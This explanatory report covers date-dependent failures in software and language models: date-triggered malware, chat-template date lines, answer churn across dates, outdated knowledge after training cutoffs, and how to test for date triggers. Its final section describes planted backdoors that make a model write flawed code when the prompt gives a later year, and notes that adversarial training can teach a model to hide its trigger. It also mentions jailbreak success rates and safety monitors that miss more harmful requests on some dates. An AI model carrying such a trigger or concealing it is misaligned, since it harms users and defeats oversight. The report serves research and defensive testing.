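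They simulated the faults, however, and their formula for the rollover differs from the real event. It adds 2³¹ seconds, a jump of about 68 years forwards, whereas a real rollover subtracts 2³² seconds, a jump of about 136 years backwards. A simple rule that rejects any timestamp decades away from the last one would catch either jump. The method is more likely to be useful against an attacker who moves the clock slowly. Comparing devices helps less if they all take the same false time, because their clocks still agree.

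### Programs written to wait for a date

The 2038 fault is an accident that an attacker can exploit, but some people deliberately write programs to do harm on a chosen date. A well-known early example is Michelangelo, a virus that researchers discovered in 1991. It spread on floppy disks and did nothing noticeable for most of the year. If a user started an infected computer on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote part of the hard disk, which usually made the files unreadable.

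Before 6 March 1992, newspapers repeated a warning that as many as five million computers could be affected. The usual source was John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software. Later accounts put the actual number at about 10,000 to 20,000. As with the year 2000, it is hard to know how much the warnings reduced the damage. Many people checked their computers before the date, and others left them off that day or set the clock to skip it. But the estimate was probably also much too high, since no one had a reliable count and the companies that supplied estimates profited from the alarm.

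The warnings were possible because a virus has to copy itself to spread. Researchers found copies of Michelangelo about a year before the publicised date and read the date in the code. A harmful program that does not copy itself gives fewer signs. In November 2025, the security company Socket reported nine such programs on NuGet, the public library where programmers download components for Microsoft's .NET software. One account had published them in 2023 and 2024, and users had downloaded them about 9,500 times in total.

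The packages did what their descriptions promised, and nearly all of their code was harmless. Those for working with databases also contained a check of the date. After set days in August 2027 and November 2028, each database operation has a 20% chance of shutting down the program that uses the package. A single crash of this kind looks like an ordinary fault. The chance that a program survives ten operations is

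0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

or about 11%, so a busy program would crash within seconds and again soon after each restart. Every affected company would have this trouble from the same date. One package, for industrial controllers, did not wait for a future date. It began to interfere soon after installation and was due to stop in June 2028.

A company that tried a database package in 2024 would have seen it work, and by 2027 the programmer who chose it may have left. Testing it with the clock set forward would reveal the crashes only if the tester chose a late enough date and ran more than one or two operations. Socket could find the dates by examining the code, which is not possible in the same way with a language model's weights. The number of affected programs is unknown, because a download may be an automatic copy or a test, while a single programmer can build a package into software that thousands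 of people use. Removing the packages from NuGet does not remove them from programs that already contain them, and the dates in 2027 and 2028 are still to come.

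## How does a language model learn today's date, and how much does the date change its answers?

A language model gets the date only as text in its input, so a new day makes the same change to the input of every instance that receives the date. The date could therefore trigger failures in many instances at the same time. Researchers recently found that changing only the date changes many individual answers, but about as many become right as become wrong, so the model's overall score hardly changes.

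### From the host's clock to the prompt

The date line often comes from the chat template, which assembles the text that the model reads. Hugging Face runs the main public library of downloadable models, and its *Writing a chat template* describes a function that a template can call to get the current time. The function reads the clock of the host, the computer that prepares the prompt. Meta's published format for its Llama 3.1 models puts two lines before the developer's own instructions. One gives December 2023 as the limit of the model's knowledge, and the other gives today's date, which is 23 July 2024 in Meta's example.

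The function uses the host's local time zone, according to *hf chat template*, the documentation of another program that fills in these templates. Servers set to UTC therefore all switch to the new date at the same moment, while other servers switch at their own local midnight. The template runs again for each request, so the date can change partway through a conversation that continues past midnight.

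Some templates insert a fixed date instead of reading the clock. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six models and found that five insert the host's date. The sixth, Llama 3.1's, inserts 26 July 2024 unless the calling program supplies another date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 among the models that insert the current date automatically, but Zahran and colleagues give the more specific account. Llama 3.2's template does read the clock, but it uses 26 July 2024 if the host's software is too old to have the clock function.

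Companies that run models for others can also add the date on their own servers. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, 15 August 2025. The model still gave the right date when he supplied his own system prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same with Qwen3, whose own template contains no date, when they used it through the provider OpenRouter. Developers cannot see or change a date line added this way.

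A missing clock function can also stop a model from running. Users in the discussion *Can't run on Ollama* could not start OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b because its template called a date function that their software did not have. That failure is obvious, but a wrong date in the prompt produces no error message.

### What year a model assumes without a date

When the prompt doesn't give the date, a model still writes as if it were some particular year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured that year in two ways.

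In the first method, the researchers gave a model the opening words "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense continuation (was, were) with that of a present or future one (is, are, will). They repeated this for every year in a range. The model's "associative" current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past. In the second method, they asked the model for the current year using ten differently worded prompts and averaged the answers to get its "declarative" current year.

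The grammatical year was a good guide to the age of the training data. In 13 models that had only undergone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it differed from the end of the data by an average of 0.85 years. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts text from different dates, was off by 2.71 years. Asking these models directly worked badly. The smaller version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years.

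Fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from example conversations, changed that. Afterward, both sizes of OLMo 2 answered 2023 to all ten prompts. Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning after adding a constant to every year in the examples, and the stated year moved by the same amount, to within a year. When they removed all examples containing years, the model settled on 2021. The year a model states therefore depends largely on the years in its fine-tuning examples.

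The team also tested whether a line in the system prompt can correct the assumed year. They used 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, on a version of the smaller OLMo 2 fine-tuned with such a line. When asked for the year, the model gave the target in 94.6% of cases. The year at which it began to favor present and future verb forms matched the target in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. With 2223 in the system prompt, for example, it answered 2223 but began to favor those forms at 2023. Results for larger models from other makers varied. The best of them, a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, gave the target year every time and matched it in grammar 53.3% of the time.

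A date line reliably changes the date a model gives when asked, at least in models trained to use one, but it has much less effect on answers that rely on what the model learned in pretraining. It also adds no knowledge of events after the training cutoff.

### What happens when only the date changes

Zahran and colleagues tested whether the date affects answers that have nothing to do with it. They ran six open models with 3 to 24 billion weights on four benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with fixed marking rules. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and the team used only four of its subjects. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, IFEval checks whether an answer follows instructions such as "use no commas", and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. Each model answered 96 items from each benchmark.

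The models always chose the most probable next word, and everything except the date stayed the same. A second run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference between two dates must come from the date. The researchers used nine dates between 2024 and 2026 and compared all 36 pairs. For each pair, they measured churn, the share of items that switched between correct and incorrect.

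The median churn over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark was 6.6%, or about six of the 96 items, and the highest was 23.7%. Moving the date forward by one day produced a median churn of 4.3%. For comparison, the team kept the date fixed and changed the batch size, the number of requests the computer processes together, which slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic. This produced a churn of 4.2%.

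| Model | Churn between two dates (%) | Churn after one day (%) | Churn from batch size (%) | Answers with different wording on two dates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 68 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 68 |
| Granite 3.3, 8 billion | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 69 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 38 |
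| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 81 |

In the last four models, moving the date by one day changes about as many answers as moving it by months or years, and almost any small change to the text would probably have the same effect. A one-day change affects fewer answers in the two Llama models because their output depends more on the month.

In one example, changing the date by two days changed Llama 3.2's answer to a maths problem. The model was asked to solve x² + 1 = 0 in a number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. With the date 10 February 2025, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2, treated 2 as nonzero and answered that there was no solution. With the date 12 February 2025, it correctly got zero and gave the solution x = 1.

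### Why the score hardly moves

A model's accuracy on a benchmark changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points between two of the dates. Llama 3.1's results on IFEval show how accuracy can change this little while churn is much larger. The table compares its results for 14 July 2026 with those for 17 January 2026, one of the dates that changed this model's output most.

| | Right with the January date | Wrong with the January date | Total |
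|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the July date | 61 | 7 | 68 |
| Wrong with the July date | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

The score is 68 out of 96 (70.8%) on both dates, but 14 items switched, a churn of 14.6%. Someone who compared only the scores would conclude that the date made no difference.

In this example the two groups cancel exactly, which is a coincidence. A more typical case has six switches. If each is equally likely to go either way, as with six coin tosses, the two groups differ by 1.9 items on average:

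1.875 ÷ 96 = 2.0 percentage points

This is close to the 2.3 points that Zahran and colleagues measured, so most of the score changes look like chance. On a test with a hundred times as many items and the same proportion of items switching, that would be about 600 items, but the score would typically move by only 0.2 points.

The one clear exception was gpt-oss on IFEval, where its score ranged from 49.0% to 72.9% depending on the date. With its worst date, 2 February 2024, the model kept writing without ever reaching a final answer on 42 of the 96 items, compared with 28 at the baseline date. Relative to the baseline, 22 items went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, a net loss of 12.5 points. After the researchers corrected for the number of dates they had tried, neither this loss nor any other at a date between 2024 and 2026 was statistically significant. With only 96 items,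 however, the test could miss a real loss of a few points.

### Every date of a year

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested more dates and larger models. They ran nine models, ranging from 4 to 120 billion weights, with every date in 2024. They wrote the date into a fixed system prompt instead of using each model's own template. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics, programming and translation, and reported the gap between the best and the worst date.

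On multiple-choice questions, the gap averaged 2.5 percentage points and was largest, at 6.1 points, for the largest gpt-oss model on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The gap averaged 7.8 points on GSM8K, with a maximum of 14.4, and the largest gap on HumanEval was 7.3 points. Changing the date also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3-Next led the nine models on MMLU when the date was 26 June 2024, but the largest gpt-oss model overtook it when the date was 27 June, and the larger Llama 3.1 moved from fifth place to third.

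These figures are gaps between the best and worst of more than 360 results, so they are much larger than the average difference of 2.3 points between two random dates. Even if results scatter at random, the best and worst of that many typically lie about six standard deviations apart. An average difference of 2.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, and therefore a gap of about 12 points over a whole year, so the two studies roughly agree.

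Two features of the design probably widened the gaps on the longer tasks. The models drew words at random on those tasks, with a fixed random seed, instead of always choosing the most probable word, so a slight change in the probabilities could change which word was drawn. The mathematics test also seems to have been small. Eight of the nine gaps on GSM8K are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the team used about a tenth of the test's 1,319 questions. The largest gap would then be about 19 questions.

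The team found no date that was bad across models and tests, which is their most useful result on common-cause failure. On the same test, two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was also 51% for one model on two different tests. If a date lowers Llama's score on science questions, that therefore doesn't help predict its score on other questions or the scores of other models.

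They also found that the answers that changed tended to be ones the model was less sure of. On MMLU, the smaller Llama 3.1 gave an average probability of 84% to the answers that stayed the same all year, but only 42% to those that changed. If a model gives answer A a probability of 41% and answer B 40% (illustrative figures), a tiny shift from a different date is enough to put B ahead. The same shift makes no difference if A has 84%. The smallest Gemma 3 model was an exception, with an average confidence of 89% even in the answers that changed.

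Such shifts have more chances to occur in longer answers. Once one word differs, every later word depends on it, which can change the reasoning. When the researchers asked the smaller Llama 3.1 to reason step by step before answering, its MMLU score became more sensitive to the date.

In their tests, the model's score varied by 0.78% of its average across dates, 0.78% across rewordings of the system prompt, and 0.61% across batch sizes. This differs slightly from the result of Zahran and colleagues, who found no difference between the date and batch size. Models react to almost any change in their input, and the date differs from other inputs mainly because it changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

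Their only test of a commercial model is weaker evidence. They ran GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's servers on seven consecutive days in December 2025, and its score on GPQA varied by up to 4 percentage points, or about eight questions. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. But the researchers could not set the date themselves, so they could not rule out that OpenAI had changed something else between days.

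### Dates from a wrong clock

Computers that lose their clock setting often restart at 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000, and a template would pass that date on to the model. Zahran and colleagues tested both dates. Accuracy changed by −6.2 to +5.2 points from the baseline across the 24 combinations, much as it did with random dates. A prompt date from before the end of a model's training data did not stop any of the models from working.

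The date can also change how often a model refuses requests. The team had 786 jailbreaks for Llama 3.2, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. All of them worked with the date 26 April 2026. With other dates between 2024 and 2026, 68% to 85% still worked. With 1 January 1970, the model refused more often, and only 45% worked.

The same tendency probably explains the worst results. When the researchers searched all years for harmful dates, they found some that lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 36.5 points, mostly because the models refused to answer. The other four models had no statistically significant loss. A faulty clock is unlikely to show the worst of these dates, 17 January 3846, and Llama 3.1's template does not read the clock anyway.

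A more realistic danger is 13 December 1901, the date a 32-bit computer shows after the 2038 rollover. On IFEval, Llama 3.2 lost 5 to 21 points when the date was set to 14 July in various years from 1800 to 1990. The tests did not include 13 December 1901, and few people will still be running this model in 2038. But an attacker who can falsify a host's clock could set it to 1901 before then.

### A shared change with scattered effects

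A new date reaches many instances of a language model at once, just as a leap second reaches many servers. If the instances all receive the same question and always choose the most probable word, a new date that changes one instance's answer will change every instance's answer in the same way, so asking a second instance will not reveal a mistake.

Across different questions, however, a new date changes about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so users as a group receive answers of about the same quality. In the leap-day fault in Microsoft's cloud service, by contrast, every new virtual machine failed. A company would have trouble even detecting the date's effect, because it rarely asks its model the same questions every day.

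A shared date does more harm when it pushes many decisions in the same direction. Zahran and colleagues found a small example in activation monitors, simple programs that read a model's internal signals and flag harmful requests. They trained monitors for Llama 3.2 with one date in the prompt, and the monitors then missed 2.4% of harmful requests. With dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, the monitors missed 3.7% to 4.4%. Every instance with the same monitor would be slightly less protected on those days. For dates between 2024 and 2026, the team found no comparable effect on how often models refuse harmless requests.

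Most of this evidence comes from small models and short tasks. The largest model Zahran's team tested has 24 billion weights, and each item needed only one answer. Neither study tested a model that works through hundreds of steps on its own, such as one that repairs software. An early difference could lead such a model to act very differently than it would have the day before, and it is not known whether those differences would also cancel out. The results also don't cover models deliberately trained to react to a date.

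### Fixing the date in tests

Researchers cannot exactly repeat a test if the prompt has changed since the first run. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation stacks, the programs that put a benchmark's questions to a model and mark the answers. None fixes the date by default or records it in the results. The team also read 16 conference papers based on model runs with the current date in the template. Thirteen name the type of processor, but none gives the date in the prompt.

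The date of a test run doesn't reliably show what date the model was given. Saved prompts from one public ranking of open models show that Llama 3.2 was given the date 26 July 2024 in a test run on 27 September, evidently because the software used the template's fallback date.

Zahran's team recommends fixing the date, logging it with every result and reporting it alongside the other settings. Many templates have an option to fix the date, and *hf chat template* provides a clock that always shows the same time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date line where possible. In their multiple-choice tests, every model's score without a date fell within the range of its scores with one, so removing the line did not noticeably raise or lower scores.

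Either method makes a test repeatable, but the score still depends partly on how the model happens to respond to one particular prompt. Running the test with several dates shows how much the score varies, but takes more computing time. A fixed date is also unsuitable for a public service, where people ask what day it is or how long they have until a deadline. If the provider inserts the date on its own servers, researchers can report the day they ran the test but cannot repeat it with that date later.

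## What goes wrong at the same time in models with the same training cutoff?

When a law, an office holder or a safe software version changes after a model's training data ends, every instance of the model still has the old answer. Other models trained on text from the same period often have it too. This can produce a common-cause failure, but it usually develops slowly and affects only questions about things that have changed. Search can prevent much of it if the system runs a search and finds the right page.

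### One model, several cutoffs

Companies usually publish a single training cutoff for each model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish this reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model matches most closely. To find the effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions from 2016 to 2023 of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which month's text each model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models predicted the 2019 versions best.

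The cause was old text elsewhere in the training data. A new crawl of the web still contains many old pages, including old versions of Wikipedia articles copied to other sites. Dataset builders try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ slightly, so an old version of an article can appear many times and the newest version only once.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 to look for models' training cutoffs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. The second drop is close to the model's reported cutoff of January 2025. Part of each drop came from the model declining to answer, which it did for 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in the three periods. Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell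 for events from September 2023, almost a year before the cutoff that the researchers list for it. When they asked the model for its cutoff, it gave September 2021.

The effective cutoff also varies by subject and by individual fact. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy was lowest for market prices from March 2026, industries and supply chains from June, and economic policy from August. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were both least accurate on facts from June 2026, although OpenAI reports cutoffs of 16 February and 30 April. When Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 about 18 facts that change regularly, it gave current answers for some and outdated answers for others. Two models with the same reported cutoff can therefore get different facts wrong.

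### Vietnam's new map

When something changes in the world, such as a law taking effect, a model's answer about it becomes wrong in every instance at once. Nothing changes inside the model when the cutoff itself passes. Unlike with a two-digit-year fault, the model can give an old fact even when it has today's date right.

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. The National Assembly had adopted the new map of provinces only 19 days earlier. Every postal address lost its district, and most changed in other ways too. For example, an address in Bến Nghé ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City is now in Sài Gòn ward, Ho Chi Minh City. All of Bình Dương province also became part of Ho Chi Minh City.

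*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) turns the official conversion table into 7,995 questions. Almost every question whose answer changed includes both the old and new answers, so the scoring program can separate outdated answers from other mistakes. Places the reform did not change serve as a control.

Seven small models that had not learned of the reform answered 73% to 91% of the control questions correctly. These were easy, because the question itself named the right place. Where both the province and the ward had changed, the same models got at most 1% right, and 88% to 95% of their answers were the old ones. Even if the exceptions never coincided, any two of these models gave the same outdated answer to at least about three-quarters of the questions:

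88% + 88% − 100% = 76%

Later training data helped only partly. Phan and Nguyen tested whether 67 models could give the new province for old addresses. When the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation, at least 20 models gave the right province for half the addresses or more. When it mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised the figure to 100% for six of the 20, but only to 20% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

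These models have evidently stored both maps and use the old one by default. Phan and Nguyen suggest this is because far more text describes the old map, but they did not examine any training data. Some of the old answers are also defensible. A question that names an abolished district can be read as referring to the old map, and some Claude models gave the old province and then added that it had changed.

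### Where the date stands in the prompt

Developers usually put today's date in the system prompt, and Phan and Nguyen tested whether that is enough to prevent outdated answers. They asked about 80 wards from provinces that had been absorbed into others, without naming the province. The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province. Some models used reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering.

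| Where the model got the date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% in ten of 12 models, 19% and 31% in the others | 29–78% in four models, at most 10% in two Claude models |
| "As of …" at the start of the question | 10–86% in seven of eight models, 1% in the other | 0% in seven of eight models, 31% in the other |
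| An earlier message or the result of a date tool | 69–99% | 29% at best, in the one model tested |

Even with the date in the system prompt, most models therefore still answer from the old map unless they reason, and some do so even when they reason. A tool that looks up the date did not help either. Without an instruction to use it, five of six models never called it, and the sixth called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

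Putting the date in the question lowered the accuracy of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 by 18 to 21 points on wards that had not changed province, because the models moved some of them into a neighbouring one. Phan and Nguyen planned these comparisons of placement only after seeing their main results, and most are based on a single run. They estimate that 80 wards are too few to detect differences of less than about 20 points.

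The date in the prompt had a particularly strong effect on Meta's Muse Glimmer. With the current date, which its chat template supplies, the model gave the new province for 55% of old addresses. This fell to 9% when the researchers removed the lines with the date and the cutoff. With a date from before the reform, 99% of the answers gave only the old province. If a template like this takes the date from the host, a clock that slips back to early 2025 would make the model return to the old provinces for every user of that machine.

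### A captured president and a missing year

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, denied it too. *Wired* blamed the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's weights almost certainly did not change over the next two days, and CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that it answered the same question correctly on 5 January, after searching the web.

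CJR attributes the failure to the automatic decision about when to search, not to the cutoff. The failure probably required both, since a model with the event in its training data would not have needed to search. Consistent with this, a Perplexity spokesperson said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing on it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, notes in his commentary *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

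In the same week, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, wrongly answered that 2027 was not next year. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) describes one answer that gave 2026 as next year, as if it were still 2025. That error could come from the year a model defaults to when it has no date. Futurism quoted another answer that correctly gave the current year as 2026 but gave 2028 as next year, which outdated knowledge cannot explain. ChatGPT also had trouble with the question.

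These answers appeared around the new year, but a similar error had occurred earlier. According to Android Authority (2025), AI Overviews got the current year wrong in late May 2025, and Google had corrected the answer by 30 May. The reports don't establish a cause for either episode, and neither episode is good evidence of a fault triggered by the turn of the year.

### Old versions of software libraries

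Programmers build software from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code released in numbered versions. A language model that writes a program often chooses the versions too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to note each library's version. In 37% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the model, at least one version had a publicly listed security flaw.

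The models mostly chose the same library versions. When they gave a version number for requests, a library for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 75% of the time, although the library has more than 50 versions. If someone finds a flaw in that version, it will affect programs written with the help of different companies' models.

The training cutoff explains only a minority of these flaws. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of them were already public before its cutoff. The median version a model chose was 9 to 31 months older than its cutoff, probably because a version that has been out for years appears in far more text than a new one. The other 9% to 28% of the flaws became public after the cutoff. This share will grow while a model stays in use, because it keeps choosing the same versions and people keep finding flaws in them.

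These percentages are approximate. Wang and colleagues got the cutoffs for six of the ten models by asking the models themselves, a method that Pęzik and colleagues found can be wrong by years. Qwen3.5-397B gave January 2026, but Li and colleagues place the end of its financial knowledge around April 2025. With that date, its versions would lag by about 22 months instead of 31. The counts of flaws also include some versions that no model chose, because Wang and colleagues filled in the newest release whenever a model didn't specify a version.

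Old versions can also stop programs from running. Python 3.12, released in October 2023, dropped a component that many older libraries need during installation. In a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic check on Python 3.10, but only 34% did on Python 3.12. The rate fell for nine of the ten models. A company that upgrades Python on all its machines in one night could therefore break many such programs at the same time. Python 3.12 came out before the cutoff of every model tested, so the cutoff was not the cause here either.

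### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, which makes one less useful for checking the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a harder set, mostly with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

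When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. This was also true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model marks another's answers, it accepts the mistakes they share, and Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models weaker than the marker.

They also simulated a job market in which each company uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 companies making independent choices, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. The share of applicants rejected by all 20 would be

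0.75²⁰ = 0.3%

In the simulation it was about 20%. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because the companies were all filling the same job and some applicants suited it better than others.

None of this isolates the effect of the training cutoff. Kim and colleagues' main analysis does not include it, and most of their questions are about knowledge that does not go out of date. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) comes closer. It compares how models from different providers scored the text of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Across 21 pairs of providers, the correlation between the gap in cutoff dates and the models' agreement was 0.00. But the models were given the text, so this test depends much less on stored facts than a question about a Vietnamese address does.

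The gap between two cutoffs is also a poor measure of shared outdated knowledge. Models with cutoffs in December 2023 and December 2024 both lack the Vietnamese reform and will tend to give the same outdated answer, despite the year between them. Models with cutoffs in May and September 2025 may disagree, though only four months apart, because the reform came between them. A better experiment would be to train otherwise identical models on data ending at different dates, then compare their answers about facts that changed in between. Phan and Nguyen could not check whether reported cutoffs predict which models know of the reform, because few companies report them.

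### How far the year 2000 comparison holds

Vietnam's reform resembles the year 2000 problem in that it had a fixed date that everyone could know beforehand, and the same error appeared in systems from many makers. Most facts, such as prices, office holders and software versions, change on different days, so a model becomes outdated gradually. The training data also tails off instead of stopping abruptly. Claude Haiku 5.5's overall accuracy on financial facts declined over eight months, from October 2025 to June 2026.

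The harm an outdated fact does depends on who asks about it. A payroll program that stored years as two digits had to handle the new date as soon as it ran in January 2000. An outdated map of Vietnam causes no errors until someone asks about a Vietnamese address. A delivery company that runs every address through one model could have thousands of errors on the first morning, while most other users of the same model would have none.

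Like the British hospitals' wrong risk estimates in 2000, outdated answers are also harder to notice than a crash. A programmer could fix a date bug by finding and correcting the faulty line, but Pęzik and colleagues note that further training on new facts can damage what a model learned before, so companies seldom update a released model. They usually wait for the next model and supply current information in the prompt until then.

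### Search and supplied documents

Models answer much more accurately when the prompt includes a current document. The seven small models answered 32% to 35% of the questions about Vietnam correctly without one, and 71% to 98% of a smaller sample when given a passage written after the reform. But a search often returns old and new pages together. When Phan and Nguyen supplied both, 14% to 30% of the small models' answers were outdated, compared with 2% to 19% with the new passage alone. Labelling each passage with its date recovered at most four percentage points.

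Five models that already knew of the reform did much better with the mixed passages, giving outdated answers in at most 5% of cases. These models were also mostly larger, which may partly explain the difference. All the models would probably make more errors with real search results, because the researchers generated most of the new passages from the official tables, and those passages were clearer than ordinary web pages.

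Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to choose safe versions of software libraries made no meaningful difference, but giving it a list of versions from an outside source greatly reduced the number of flaws. Someone has to keep that list current. Choosing a slightly newer version is often not enough, because for 95% of the flawed versions, every release in the same major series had at least one known flaw.

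Search also gives the models a new shared dependency. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking major chatbots about claims it was about to publish articles on. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated image of a Ryanair aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving the wrong one.

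Before those articles appeared, the chatbots may have had no good source to find, however recent their training data. A wrong or missing page can therefore mislead models with different cutoffs and from different companies. However, anyone who runs a website can correct a page in minutes, and the correction can then reach every model that reads it without retraining. If the search service fails or the system doesn't use it, all instances fall back on the same stored answers.

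## Can a model's behaviour be made to switch on a date, and can testing find it first?

Researchers have trained language models that behave well when the prompt gives one year and badly when it gives the next. Unlike an ordinary change of date, which improves some answers and worsens others, this switch only makes answers worse. Testers can look for it by giving the model future dates, which works if the bad behaviour is fairly common and depends only on the stated date. Methods that examine the model's internal numbers have detected most of the hidden behaviours that researchers planted, but few of those experiments used a date as the trigger.

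### Safe code in one year, flawed code in the next

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only under a particular condition. In 2024, Anthropic published work on models with a backdoor that depended on the current year given in the prompt. When asked programming questions, the models wrote safe code if the year was 2023 and code with security flaws if it was 2024. One task was to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The flawed version let a malicious user slip database commands into the message. The two versions looked so similar that only a reviewer who knew this kind of attack would have noticed the difference.

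Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), backdoors can survive fine-tuning, training on human ratings of the model's answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad answers and correct them. Adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) adds that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models. Like a staged software release, safety training can correct only the behaviour that appears while it is under way, so it misses behaviour that depends on a later year.

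The researchers planted these backdoors, so their results do not show that any released model has such a trigger, or that a model can develop one without anyone training it to. Anthropic itself writes that the research provides little information about what a deceptive model would look like if it arose naturally.

Models that someone has tampered with are a more immediate concern. Hasan and Hossain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to a public library and call it safe. People who download it usually cannot see the training data. Unlike the code of the harmful NuGet packages, a model's weights contain no readable date, so a tester has to find the date some other way.

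### Setting the model's date forward

In 1999, engineers tested machines by setting their clocks forward, and a tester can do much the same with a language model by changing the date in its prompt. Testing a model is easier in one respect, because the tester can experiment on a second instance with the same weights without disturbing users, while engineers in 1999 could not copy a national power grid to test it.

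Testing a model for a hidden date trigger is harder in other respects. Engineers working on the year 2000 problem knew which date to test, but a hidden trigger could be any date. A program that cannot handle the year 2000 also fails every time it makes the same calculation, while a model with a backdoor may misbehave on only a few prompts.

Suppose that after the trigger date a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts. The chance that 300 different prompts all get normal answers is

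0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

so the tester has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Three years that include a leap year have 1,096 days. Testing every one takes

1,096 × 300 = 328,800 runs

while testing only the first day of each month takes

36 × 300 = 10,800 runs

The cost depends heavily on how often the triggered model misbehaves. For a 95% chance of detection, the number of prompts per date is about three divided by that rate:

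| Prompts on which the triggered model misbehaves | Prompts per date | Runs for 36 monthly dates | Runs for all 1,096 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1,080 | 32,880 |
| 1% | 300 | 10,800 | 328,800 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 108,000 | 3,288,000 |

Testing one date a month is enough if the behaviour lasts at least a month. A trigger that covers a whole year, as in the 2024 models, would include twelve of those dates. If the behaviour lasts a week, monthly dates have only about a 23% chance of falling within it, so the tester needs weekly dates, which take 47,100 runs. If it lasts a single day, the 36 monthly dates have about a 3% chance of including it.

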